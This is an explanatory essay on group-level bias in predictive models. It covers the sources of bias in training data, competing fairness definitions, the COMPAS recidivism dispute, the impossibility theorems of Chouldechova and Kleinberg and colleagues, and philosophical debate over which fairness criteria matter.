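# Correcting predictive models for bias against groups: the methods, the competing definitions of fairness, and the problem of what to predict

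## What is group-level bias in a predictive model?

A predictive model is a rule, learned by a computer from past cases, that uses what an organisation knows about a person to guess something it does not know. Banks use such models to guess who will repay a loan, employers use them to rank job candidates, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. A model has group-level bias when its guesses are systematically wrong or harmful in ways that depend on a person's group, such as their sex, race or citizenship. Much of this bias comes from the past cases. If police make arrests more readily in one neighbourhood than in another, arrest records exaggerate the difference in crime, and so will a model that learns from those records.

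In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers argued about how to measure unfairness, largely because of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and then mostly dropped the subject. Computer scientists took it up around 2008. Interest rose sharply after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company behind COMPAS disputed the analysis.

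### From past cases to a decision

Training starts from a table of past cases with one row per person. Most columns hold features, the model's inputs, such as income or years of experience. One column holds the label, the recorded outcome, such as whether the person repaid a loan or was arrested. The training program searches for a formula that reproduces the labels from the features as closely as possible, for instance by minimizing the sum of the squared differences between the formula's scores and the labels.

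*Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, explains that with unlimited data the best such formula would amount to a lookup table. For each combination of features, the table would give the share of people whose label was positive. If 70 of every 100 past applicants with a certain income and credit history repaid, the next applicant like them would get a score of 0.7. Real data never fill the whole table (twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations), so training algorithms approximate it.

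To turn scores into decisions, somebody has to choose a threshold and approve everyone who scores above it. A threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest mistakes, which is best when both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Otherwise, the best threshold is different. Suppose a bank loses four times as much when a borrower defaults as it earns when one repays. Relative to those earnings, lending to someone with score *r* costs the bank 4(1 − *r*) on average and refusing costs it *r* in lost profit, so lending pays only when *r* is above 0.8.

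Builders test a model on cases they kept out of its training. For example, they might use 100 past borrowers, 70 of whom repaid, and count repayment as the positive outcome.

| | Repaid (70 people) | Defaulted (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold | 63 true positives | 12 false positives |
| Score below the threshold | 7 false negatives | 18 true negatives |

The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the model correctly identifies, here 63 of 70, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it wrongly classifies as positive, here 12 of 30, or 40%. Precision is the share of predicted positives that are actual positives. Of the 75 people who scored above the threshold, 63 repaid, so precision is 84%. Raising the threshold can lower the true and false positive rates but never raise them, because it only reduces the number of people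 who pass. Most fairness definitions compare one of these figures between groups. "Positive" refers to the outcome the model looks for, whether good or bad. In a model that looks for fraud, fraud is the positive outcome, and a false positive is an innocent person under suspicion.

### The record and what it stands for

All of these counts assume that the labels are right. This is reasonable for loans, because the bank knows who repaid, but not for crime. Nobody can observe who committed every offence, so the builders of criminal risk models train them on arrests. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, contrasts crime with failure to appear for trial, which a court can record exactly.

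When a model is trained on arrest records, the arrest is the observed label, meaning the outcome in the training data, and the offence is the true label, meaning the outcome that people take the record to represent. Arrest records may be completely accurate and still be a poor guide to offending. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* argues that an SAT score measures very well how good someone is at taking the SAT, the American college entrance test, and that the question of bias arises only when a college reads the score as a measure of something else. Similarly, more data of the same kind will make a model trained on arrests better at predicting arrests, but not at predicting offences.

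Researchers can seldom compare the true label with the observed one. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, use one of the few datasets that allow it. For this dataset, two other researchers, Lenders and Calders, primed annotators to be biased against male students, then asked them to guess from the records of 856 students who had passed an exam. The exam result can serve as the true label and the guess as the observed one.

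### Where bias enters

Label bias is error in the observed labels that differs systematically between groups. For example, if managers rate one group lower for the same work, a model trained on their performance reviews will too. The error can also lie in the choice of label, as when medical spending is used as a proxy for medical need. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) distinguishes label bias from label noise, which is generic disagreement between the recorded label and the intended one. Random mistakes in performance reviews affect all groups alike and tend to average out over enough cases, but a model will learn to reproduce ratings that are consistently too low for one group.

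Measurement bias is the same sort of error in the features. Adriaensen and colleagues give the example of an employer or lender who measures job stability by days worked in the past three years, which counts against women who took maternity leave. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, use "measurement bias" for faulty labels as well. Separating label errors from feature errors is useful in practice because a model in use no longer needs labels, but the faulty feature still goes into every new prediction.

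Selection bias arises when people or outcomes are missing from the data for reasons linked to group or outcome. Boston once collected pothole reports through a smartphone app that detected bumps automatically. Smartphones were more common in wealthy districts than in poor ones or those with many elderly residents, so the data reflected where the phones were as well as where the potholes were. Lenders have a version of this problem, since they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) discusses it as the selective labels problem. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud, may be a more serious case. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, point out that the data behind the administration's risk model relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people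 reported foreigners more readily than Dutch nationals for the same conduct, fraud by Dutch nationals would have been missing from the data. They present this as plausible but not established.

Historical bias can exist even when the data are accurate, because the data record the effects of unfair treatment. For example, discrimination may have kept a group out of good jobs, so that its members have lower incomes and default on loans more often. An audit of the data would find no errors to correct. Suresh and Guttag give another example. Women ran 5% of the Fortune 500 companies in 2018, but better measurement cannot settle whether 5% of the pictures in an image search for "CEO" should show women.

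These distinctions determine which remedies might work. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles. She adds photographs of women to the data, which reduces the problem. A colleague whose model rates female job candidates too low tries the same fix and collects many more records of women, but it doesn't help because the human ratings in the new records are biased in the same way as the old ones.

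Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how much the two faults matter. They deliberately damaged training data and tested the resulting models on unaltered data. In one dataset, known as Adult, a model uses US census records to predict who has a high income. The gap between men's and women's true positive rates was initially 8 percentage points. Deleting every woman from the training data raised it to 21. Changing the labels of a fifth of the high-earning women from positive to negative also raised it to 21, and changing four fifths raised it to 52. In most of their other datasets, too, the absence of a group did little harm compared with wrong labels. The experiment treats the original labels as correct, which is doubtful for some of the datasets (one concerns reoffending), so the figures measure only the effect of the added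 bias.

### Two groups and one gap

Suppose a large employer has performance reviews for 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, and a positive label means a good review. In the records, 500 people in group A and 300 in group B have a positive label. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have a given outcome, so the recorded base rates are 50% and 30%. If the features distinguish the groups well enough, a model that fits these records closely will give members of A an average score of about 0.5 and members of B about 0.3.

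The gap could have several explanations. It may be real, with 300 people in group B doing good work and their managers reviewing them accurately. Or 500 may have done good work, and managers marked down 200 of them. Group B may also have begun with 1,400 employees, half of them good, and lost 400 of the 700 good ones to better offers before anyone reviewed them, which would leave 300 good reviews among 1,000. Or nobody is missing and every review is accurate, but the members of group B went to worse schools or joined a workplace that made it hard for them to do well, and 500 of them would have earned a good review with the same chances as group A. These explanations can also combine. If 400 people did good work and managers marked down 100 of them, part of the gap is real and the rest comes from inaccurate reviews.

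The totals are the same in all of these scenarios. *Introduction* works through a similar hiring example and concludes that the data cannot show how much of the disparity comes from each cause.

### Why deleting the group column fails

Removing the column that records group membership, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, would not change the employer's 500 and 300 good reviews. It would not hide the groups either, because other features act as proxies for the missing column. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of résumés that omit gender and ethnicity, where location can still reveal them.

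Many features that each reveal little about a person's group can together identify it reliably. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of many unrelated, bell-shaped features. Someone who guesses a person's group from one such feature will be right 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. With 100 features the figure is 84%, and with 400 it is about 98%. *Classification* explains that if a model relied on the group column, removing that column will result in essentially the same model, because the model will reconstruct the column from the remaining features.

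Ceccon and colleagues tested how well the remaining features predict the group in real data. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen member of a group gets a higher score for membership than a randomly chosen outsider, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It was 0.93 for sex in the census data, 0.998 for sex in a set of chest X-rays, and 0.69 for race in a dataset on reoffending. Wrong labels opened the widest gaps in the datasets with the strongest proxies. A plausible explanation is that when the features identify group B, the model can learn to lower its scores for B alone. Otherwise, the wrong labels lower both groups' scores, which narrows the gap without making anyone's score more accurate.

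Removing the proxies too would often discard information that matters for the decision. The number of years someone has spent programming, for example, is linked to gender, but an employer of programmers has good reason to ask about it. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing all group information can itself create bias. A model that retains no trace of group membership must accept the same share of each group. Suppose it accepts 40% of A and 40% of B. Measured against the employer's records, it has to reject at least 100 people with good reviews in A and accept at least 100 without one in B, which is an error rate of at least 10% in each group. Whatever percentage it accepts, the two error rates add up to at least 20 points, the difference between the base rates. In the paper's experiments, which deliberately widened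 the difference in base rates in some runs, the method that came closest to removing all group information raised the gap in error rates on a Dutch dataset from 0.05 to 0.31 and made the model much less accurate.

### Two things that correction can mean

Whether those 100 acceptances in group B are errors depends on why the gap exists and on what the employer wants from a correction. Favier and colleagues distinguish two aims. An organisation can pick a fairness definition, such as equal selection rates, and make the model satisfy it with as little loss of accuracy as possible, which they call the legal constraint framework. Or it can assume that the record is a distorted copy of a fair world, work out how the distortion came about, and try to predict what an undistorted record would have contained. The second aim is judged by accuracy on the true labels, so a correction that lowers accuracy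 on the record may still be an improvement. An employer can equalise selection rates by accepting any 200 more people from group B, but it recovers the true labels only if those are the 200 whom the managers marked down. If the gap is real, there are no such people. If the gap comes from past injustice, the reviews are already true, and the "fair world" has to be one in which group B had gone to better schools, for which the employer has no records.

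## Which fairness definitions compete, and why can they not all be met?

Before an organisation can correct its model to meet a fairness definition, it has to choose one. Most of the argument since 2016 has been about five definitions. Four use only the counts of true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN) from the earlier table of borrowers, calculated separately for each group. The fifth, calibration, applies to scores.

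| Definition | What must be the same in every group | What an affected person might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | Does the model select people in my group as often as people in the other? |
| Equal opportunity | TP / (TP + FN) | I would do this job well. Is my chance of selection as high as that of a good candidate in the other group? |
| Equalized odds | TP / (TP + FN) and also FP / (FP + TN) | I will not reoffend. Is the model more likely to flag me than someone in the other group who will not reoffend either? |
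| Equal predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | The model flagged me. Is it right about my group as often as about the other? |
| Calibration within groups | Among people with score *s*, the share who have the outcome, which must equal *s* | My score is 30%. Do 30% of the people in my group with that score reoffend? |

Demographic parity ignores who has the outcome. An auditor checks equal opportunity or equalized odds by comparing the model's predictions across groups for people with the same outcome, and checks equal predictive value or calibration by comparing outcomes across groups for people with the same prediction.

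Calibration and equal predictive value are closely related, but a model can have one without the other. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and everyone above it scores 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B. If the scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, positive predictions are right 90% of the time in A and 60% in B. Carnegie Mellon University's *Algorithmic Fairness (Lecture 15)* (2021) shows that calibration guarantees equal predictive value if the scores above the threshold have the same distribution in both groups.

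### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) compared two defendants there. Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old with four juvenile misdemeanours, scored 8 after she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3 after shoplifting $86 worth of tools. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was in prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

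ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of 7,214 defendants with their arrests over the following two years. It treats a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
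| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two error rates. Both favoured white defendants, who had a lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate.

Northpointe, which makes COMPAS and now trades as equivant, rejected this. Its *Response to ProPublica* objects that the reporters chose statistics that ignore the difference in base rates, and defends COMPAS on its predictive value. About six in ten defendants with a higher-risk score can be expected to reoffend, whatever their race. Three researchers outside the company, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, reached a similar conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They found rearrest rates of 29% for white and 35% for black defendants at low risk, 53% and 56% at medium risk, and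 73% and 75% at high risk. They also objected that ProPublica had tested the score on people awaiting trial, when Northpointe had designed it for people on probation or parole.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that a stricter threshold makes the disparity worse. If only "high" scores count, black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely to get one as white defendants who did not reoffend. The response also cites a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. By its estimate, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants of the same age, sex, criminal history and later record to get a higher score. But comparing people with the same later record is another test of error rates, so the regression doesn't answer Northpointe's objection that error rates are the wrong test.

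By ProPublica's own counts, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of black defendants with higher scores. In one of its replies, ProPublica mistakenly concludes that the white defendants were more likely to reoffend, because a higher score multiplied their odds of reoffending by 2.23 and black defendants' odds by 1.61. White defendants started from lower odds, so the larger multiplier still left them less likely to reoffend.

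The data were also flawed. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that reoffenders made up 45.1% of the dataset, when the correct figure was 36.2%. This distorts the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive rates, because extra reoffenders do not change the share of non-reoffenders with a high score. The disparity that ProPublica reported therefore remains after the correction.

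### Why the error rates differed

How could COMPAS be about equally predictive for both groups and still make such different mistakes? Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, answered with a short piece of algebra. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, so that *pN* of them have the outcome. The model finds a share TPR (the true positive rate) of these, which makes *p* × TPR × *N* true positives. If a share PPV (the predictive value) of its positive predictions are right, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true one. Dividing the number of false positives by (1 − *p*)*N*, the number of people without the outcome, gives the false positive rate, FPR:

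FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Suppose the employer with 500 good reviews in group A and 300 in group B has a model with a PPV and a TPR of 70% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a good review | 500 | 300 |
| True positives (70% of these) | 350 | 210 |
| People the model accepts | 500 | 300 |
| False positives | 150 | 90 |
| People without a good review | 500 | 700 |
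| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

The derivation does not depend on how the model works. If two groups have different base rates and a model has the same PPV and TPR in both, its false positive rates must differ unless it produces no false positives. The employer could raise group B's false positive rate to 30% by accepting another 120 people from B who lack a good review, but then only half of those it accepts from B would have a good review, compared with 70% in A.

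On ProPublica's counts, the COMPAS false positive rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The identity splits this ratio into three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the difference in true positive rates (72% against 52%), and 0.85 from the slightly higher predictive value for black defendants, which narrows the gap. Base rates were therefore the largest component, though the true positive rates are not independent of them. Chouldechova notes that when predictive values are equal, the group with the higher base rate will generally have both more false positives and fewer false negatives.

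Chouldechova sets out three ways to rebalance such a score. The first keeps predictive values equal and equalises the false positive rates, but COMPAS would then have to miss about 70% of black reoffenders instead of 28%. The second keeps predictive values equal and equalises the false negative rates. If black defendants had the same predictive value and false negative rate as white defendants, their false positive rate would still be 38%, against 23% for white defendants. The third equalises both error rates and lets the predictive values differ. If both groups had the white defendants' error rates, about 70% of black defendants scored as higher-risk would reoffend, against 59% of white ones. She thinks the third way may be preferable in some cases, partly because allowing even a small difference in predictive values makes many more combinations of error rates possible.

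The choice affects people who never reoffend. Chouldechova shows that if a rule added 12 months to the sentence of anyone with a higher-risk score, the average difference in penalty between black and white non-reoffenders would be 12 months multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, that is about two and a half months. Longer criminal records do not fully explain the difference in false positive rates. Among non-reoffenders, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

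### The same conflict in scores

Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no predictions. Perhaps a model that reports a probability, and leaves the threshold to someone else, could avoid the problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it cannot. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
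- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The second and third conditions together are a version of equalized odds for scores. The theorem is that a model can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

The proof needs little more than an average. Let *y* be the average score of the people in a group who have the outcome, and *x* the average score of those who do not. The average over the whole group is then (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*. In a calibrated model this average must equal the base rate *p*, because 100 people with a score of 0.3 include 30 with the outcome, and the same goes for every other score. Rearranging gives

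*x* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

For the employer's group A, with a base rate of 50%, this means *x* = 1 − *y*. For group B, with a base rate of 30%, *x* = 3/7 × (1 − *y*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, both equations can hold only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, so that everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and have many solutions. One solution gives everyone the base rate as a score, which meets all three conditions but is useless for telling people apart.

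Calibration also rules out demographic parity here, because calibrated scores average 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B, and demographic parity would require equal averages. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can nearly meet all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem covers any way of arriving at scores, including a human judge's estimates, so going back to human decisions would not remove the conflict.

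Base rates are calculated from whatever labels the auditor uses. If the employer's managers marked down 200 good workers in group B, then half of each group truly did good work, and a model could meet all three conditions on the true labels. An audit that used the managers' reviews as labels would still find violations. Chouldechova raises the same problem for COMPAS, where the label is a new arrest. Police in the United States cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the 2015 statistics she cites, so many people counted as non-reoffenders may have reoffended. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, the base rates of 51% and 39% are wrong to an unknown extent, and so are the error rates that the dispute was about.

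### How large the gaps have to be

ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported the theorems to a general audience. Some disparity is inevitable when base rates differ between groups, but its size depends on how well the model predicts.

For calibrated scores, let *d* be the average score of people who have the outcome minus the average score of those who do not, so that *d* is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one. Putting *y* = *x* + *d* into the equation for the group average gives *x* = *p*(1 − *d*). If *d* is the same in both groups, the gap between the groups' average scores is the difference in base rates times (1 − *d*), both among people with the outcome and among people without it. A better model therefore narrows both gaps while staying calibrated. For the employer, both gaps are 20 points when *d* is 0, 12 points when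 it is 0.4, and 4 points when it is 0.8.

Yes-or-no predictions behave much the same way. If the PPV and TPR of the employer's model both rose from 70% to 90%, the false positive rate would fall from 30% to 10% for group A and from 13% to 4% for group B. The difference between the groups would shrink from 17 points to 6, but group A's rate would still be 7/3 of group B's. Whether the better model counts as fairer therefore depends partly on whether the auditor looks at the difference between the rates or their ratio.

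The improvement also has to occur in both groups. If *d* rises from 0.4 to 0.8 only in group A, people with good reviews average 0.9 in A and 0.58 in B, and the gap between those averages grows from 12 points to 32.

Equal error rates also don't show that a model is good. The Carnegie Mellon University lecture gives the example of a judge who rolls a 20-sided die for each defendant and detains only those who get a 1. The judge achieves demographic parity and equalized odds, but releases 95% of the people who will go on to reoffend. The lecture recommends discarding any model that another beats on both accuracy and fairness, and debating trade-offs only among the rest.

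### A weaker condition that fits

Since the fairness conditions cannot all be met, some philosophers have tried to keep some of them. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) kept equalized odds and looked for a weaker form of calibration that is compatible with it. Their condition, Spanning, requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores the model gives anyone in the group. If a group has a base rate of 25% and every member scores above 25%, the model fails because it overestimates the group as a whole. A calibrated model always passes, since its average score for each group equals that group's base rate.

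Their simplest example has two groups of three people. One person in the first group and two in the second have the outcome. The model gives a score of 2/3 to everyone who has the outcome and 1/3 to everyone who does not. Average scores for each outcome are the same in both groups, so equalized odds holds. The base rates, 1/3 and 2/3, also fall within the range of the scores, at its two ends. Calibration fails because nobody with a score of 1/3 has the outcome. This model perfectly separates people who have the outcome from those who do not, but another of their examples, with yes-or-no predictions, misses half the positives in each group and still meets both equalized odds and the condition on base rates.

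Some earlier proposals did not achieve this. Base Rate Tracking, for instance, requires the average score minus the base rate to be the same in each group. It is compatible with equalized odds only in the two exceptional cases of the original theorem.

Spanning achieves compatibility because it is a very weak requirement. A model passes if it gives one person in each group a score of 0 and another a score of 1. Nielsen and Stewart reply that nobody could assign such scores and be sure of preserving equalized odds without already knowing who has the outcome, and they offer Spanning only as a minimum requirement. Their reply is less convincing for large groups. Among the employer's 1,000 people in group B, two such scores would shift any average by a fraction of a point, well within a real audit's tolerance. Most models in use also already give scores on both sides of the base rate, so few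 would fail.

### Groups within groups

The results so far assume that somebody has already decided which groups to compare. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, but a high score overstated a woman's risk relative to a man's. ProPublica estimated that 61% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women.

Checking for bias by race and by sex separately is not enough, because it can miss bias against a group defined by both, such as black women. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, describes the case of five black women who sued General Motors after a layoff based on seniority. The company had hired no black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs. The court allowed a claim of race discrimination or of sex discrimination, but not of a combination of the two. It noted that General Motors had hired women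 before 1964, but those women were white.

Stewart shows that fairness criteria can likewise hold for each race and each sex but fail for combinations of the two. In his example, a model gives six people a score of 2/3 and a seventh, a white man who does not have the outcome, a score of 0. Among the six, two of the three men have the outcome, as do two of the three women, two of the three black people and two of the three white people, so the model is perfectly calibrated by race and by sex. But the only black woman and the only white man among the six both have the outcome, compared with one of the two black men and one of the two white women. If each person stood for a thousand, the model would give black women a 67% chance of the outcome when all of them had it. Equalized odds can also hold by race and by sex but fail for these combined groups.

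Stewart proves that a model that meets one of these criteria for every combination of race and sex also meets it for each race and each sex. That suggests auditing the smallest groups that matter, but there is no natural point at which to stop dividing them. A group can be as small as one person, whose base rate is either 0 or 1, so a model calibrated for every possible group would have to predict perfectly.

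The data become too sparse much sooner. ProPublica's records have six racial categories, and crossing these with two sexes and the three age bands of its regression makes 36 groups. Black and white defendants make up 85% of the people, and the other 1,064 are spread over 24 groups, an average of 44 in each. If 20 of those 44 reoffended and the model missed 8 of them, the false negative rate would be 40%, with a margin of error of about 21 points either way, which is as large as the gap between black and white defendants that began the dispute.

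## Does any of these definitions capture what fairness requires?

The impossibility theorems reveal a conflict within fairness only if fairness requires the conditions that clash. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that it requires at most one of them. He describes a predictor that is plainly fair and checks which criteria it violates. A necessary condition of fairness must hold in every fair case, so one counterexample rules a criterion out.

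### Coins and rooms

In Hedden's example, people receive weighted coins at random and are then randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It does not use room assignments, and no other method would do better on average.

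Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
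| False negative rate | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Predictive value | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictor violates demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and equal predictive value, even though the base rates are equal and the impossibility theorems therefore do not apply. In all, it violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden lists. It makes more mistakes in room B simply because coins whose chance of heads is close to 0.5 are harder to predict.

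Calibration within groups is the only one of these definitions that the predictions in the example satisfy. People with a score of 0.75 get heads 75% of the time in either room. One example does not prove that fairness requires calibration, and Hedden says only that it "perhaps" does. His reason is that if a score of 0.6 went with a 60% chance in one room and a 40% chance in the other, anyone who acted on the scores would in effect be treating people differently because of their room.

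### People are not coins

Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply to Hedden that she wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. They distinguish predictions that use data about one individual from predictions that use data about many. Tossing a coin repeatedly reveals its bias, but a court can't release the same defendant repeatedly, so a model of reoffending has to estimate the defendant's risk from what other, similar people did. They accept that Hedden's argument works for coins, but hold that it leaves open whether predictions from data about many people, which include almost all machine learning, must have equal error rates to be fair.

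Hedden's paper already contains a version without coins. In it, any calibrated model of reoffending or loan default, trained on any number of people, scores people who are assigned at random to two rooms. Every criterion except calibration can fail, depending on who ends up in which room, yet the model treats nobody unfairly because of their room. This version uses data about many people, so the distinction between the two kinds of prediction is no defense of the claim that fairness requires the other criteria.

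The rooms are still a poor model of race, because chance alone produces only small gaps between large groups. If someone randomly split the 3,283 black and white defendants in ProPublica's data who did not reoffend into two groups the size of the actual black and white groups, the false positive rates would rarely differ by more than about 3 percentage points. The real gap was 21 points, so it must have a cause connected with race, which might be the difference in base rates, biased policing, or a fault in the score. Hedden grants that race, unlike a room, has a history of oppression behind it and affects the features that a model uses. This objection narrows his conclusion but does not refute it, because unequal error rates between real social groups need an explanation but do not prove that a model is unfair.

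### One threshold, unequal error rates

Error rates can differ between groups without a double standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that error rates depend on how risk is spread across a whole group. Suppose a court knows every defendant's risk of reoffending, which is either 20% or 60%, and detains everyone whose risk is above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
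|---|---|---|
| 60% risk (the court detains them) | 50 | 20 |
| 20% risk (the court releases them) | 50 | 80 |
| Would reoffend | 40 | 28 |
| Would not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| False negative rate | 10 of 40 (25%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |

These figures show the same pattern as those for COMPAS, with more false positives in one group and more false negatives in the other. But the court treats people with the same risk the same way. Economists test for discrimination at the margin, by checking whether the least risky person the court detains is equally risky in both groups. Error rates also count everyone far from the margin, which creates what economists call the problem of infra-marginality.

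To raise group B's false positive rate to 33%, the court would have to detain 20 of its low-risk members while releasing all 50 people in group A with the same risk. To lower group A's rate to 11%, it would have to release two thirds of A's high-risk members while detaining everyone in B with the same risk.

Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk thresholds that equal false positive rates would require in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. They assumed that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a threshold of 25%. Equal false positive rates would require thresholds of about 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper assigns these figures to the opposite groups, but its conclusion that white defendants would face the stricter rule requires this order.)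 They argue that the court would detain white defendants whose risk it should tolerate, and that black neighbourhoods would suffer more crime, because most violence happens between people who know each other.

They also warn against reading a high false positive rate as a sign of poor prediction. In their model, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white ones. They could equalise the false positive rates by making the predictions for black defendants worse, which lowered that chance to 0.57, only slightly better than guessing.

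A falling false positive rate also doesn't mean that a group is better off. Suppose police arrested another 60 people from group A for minor drug offences, and the court correctly judged that none would reoffend and released them all. Group A's false positive rate would drop from 33% to 17%, even though 60 more of its members had been arrested.

All of this assumes that the risk estimates are right. The Broward estimates measure the risk of arrest rather than the risk of offending. If police are more likely to arrest black offenders than white ones, a single threshold for the risk of arrest amounts to two different thresholds for the risk of offending. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that detention might harm one group more than another, which could justify separate thresholds. Infra-marginality explains how a fair rule can produce unequal error rates,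 but it doesn't show that the rule in use is fair.

### Who has a complaint?

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues on moral grounds against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. He imagines a teacher who grades two sections of a course, in which every paper deserves either an A or a B. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. So 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A in section 1 get a B (10%), compared with 4 of the 10 in section 2 (40%).

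Filbert, one of those four, complains that he would have been safer in section 1. Long replies that the same teacher would have applied the same standard to the same paper there. Filbert can complain about his grade, but he has no reason to wish he had been in the other section, so he can't complain that the grading was unfair to his own. Long concludes that if no member of a group has such a complaint, the difference in rates is not unfair to the group.

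This argument works only if Filbert's paper stays fixed. If the teacher made mistakes at random among the papers that deserved an A, Filbert would have had a 10% chance of a wrong grade in section 1 and a 40% chance in section 2, and good reason to want to move. Long has to assume that the grade depends on the paper alone, so a larger share of the papers that deserved an A must have looked like B papers in section 2. His numbers are also hard to reconcile with his view that fairness requires calibration when the harms of mistakes are the same for everyone. The Bs are equally reliable in both sections, but 18 of the 20 students who get an A in section 1 deserve it, compared with 6 of 10 in section 2.

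Another of Long's examples avoids this weakness. Suppose a city used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants would again have the higher false positive rate, but now a false positive is someone who receives money. To equalise the rates, the city would have to set a higher threshold for black defendants, which would deny some of them money that it gave to equally risky white defendants. Long accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. If a court detains many harmless people from one community, each further detention may do that community more damage, which would be a reason to raise the threshold for its members.

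The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives error rates more weight in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, report her view that equal predictive accuracy mainly concerns what a judge should believe, whereas fairness also concerns what the judge does. Any threshold strikes a balance between wrongly punishing people and wrongly sparing them. Hellman objects when that balance depends on a person's group, and she looks for signs of this in the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In ProPublica's figures, the ratio was 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, which may be a sign that the balance was tilted towards caution for black defendants and leniency for white ones.

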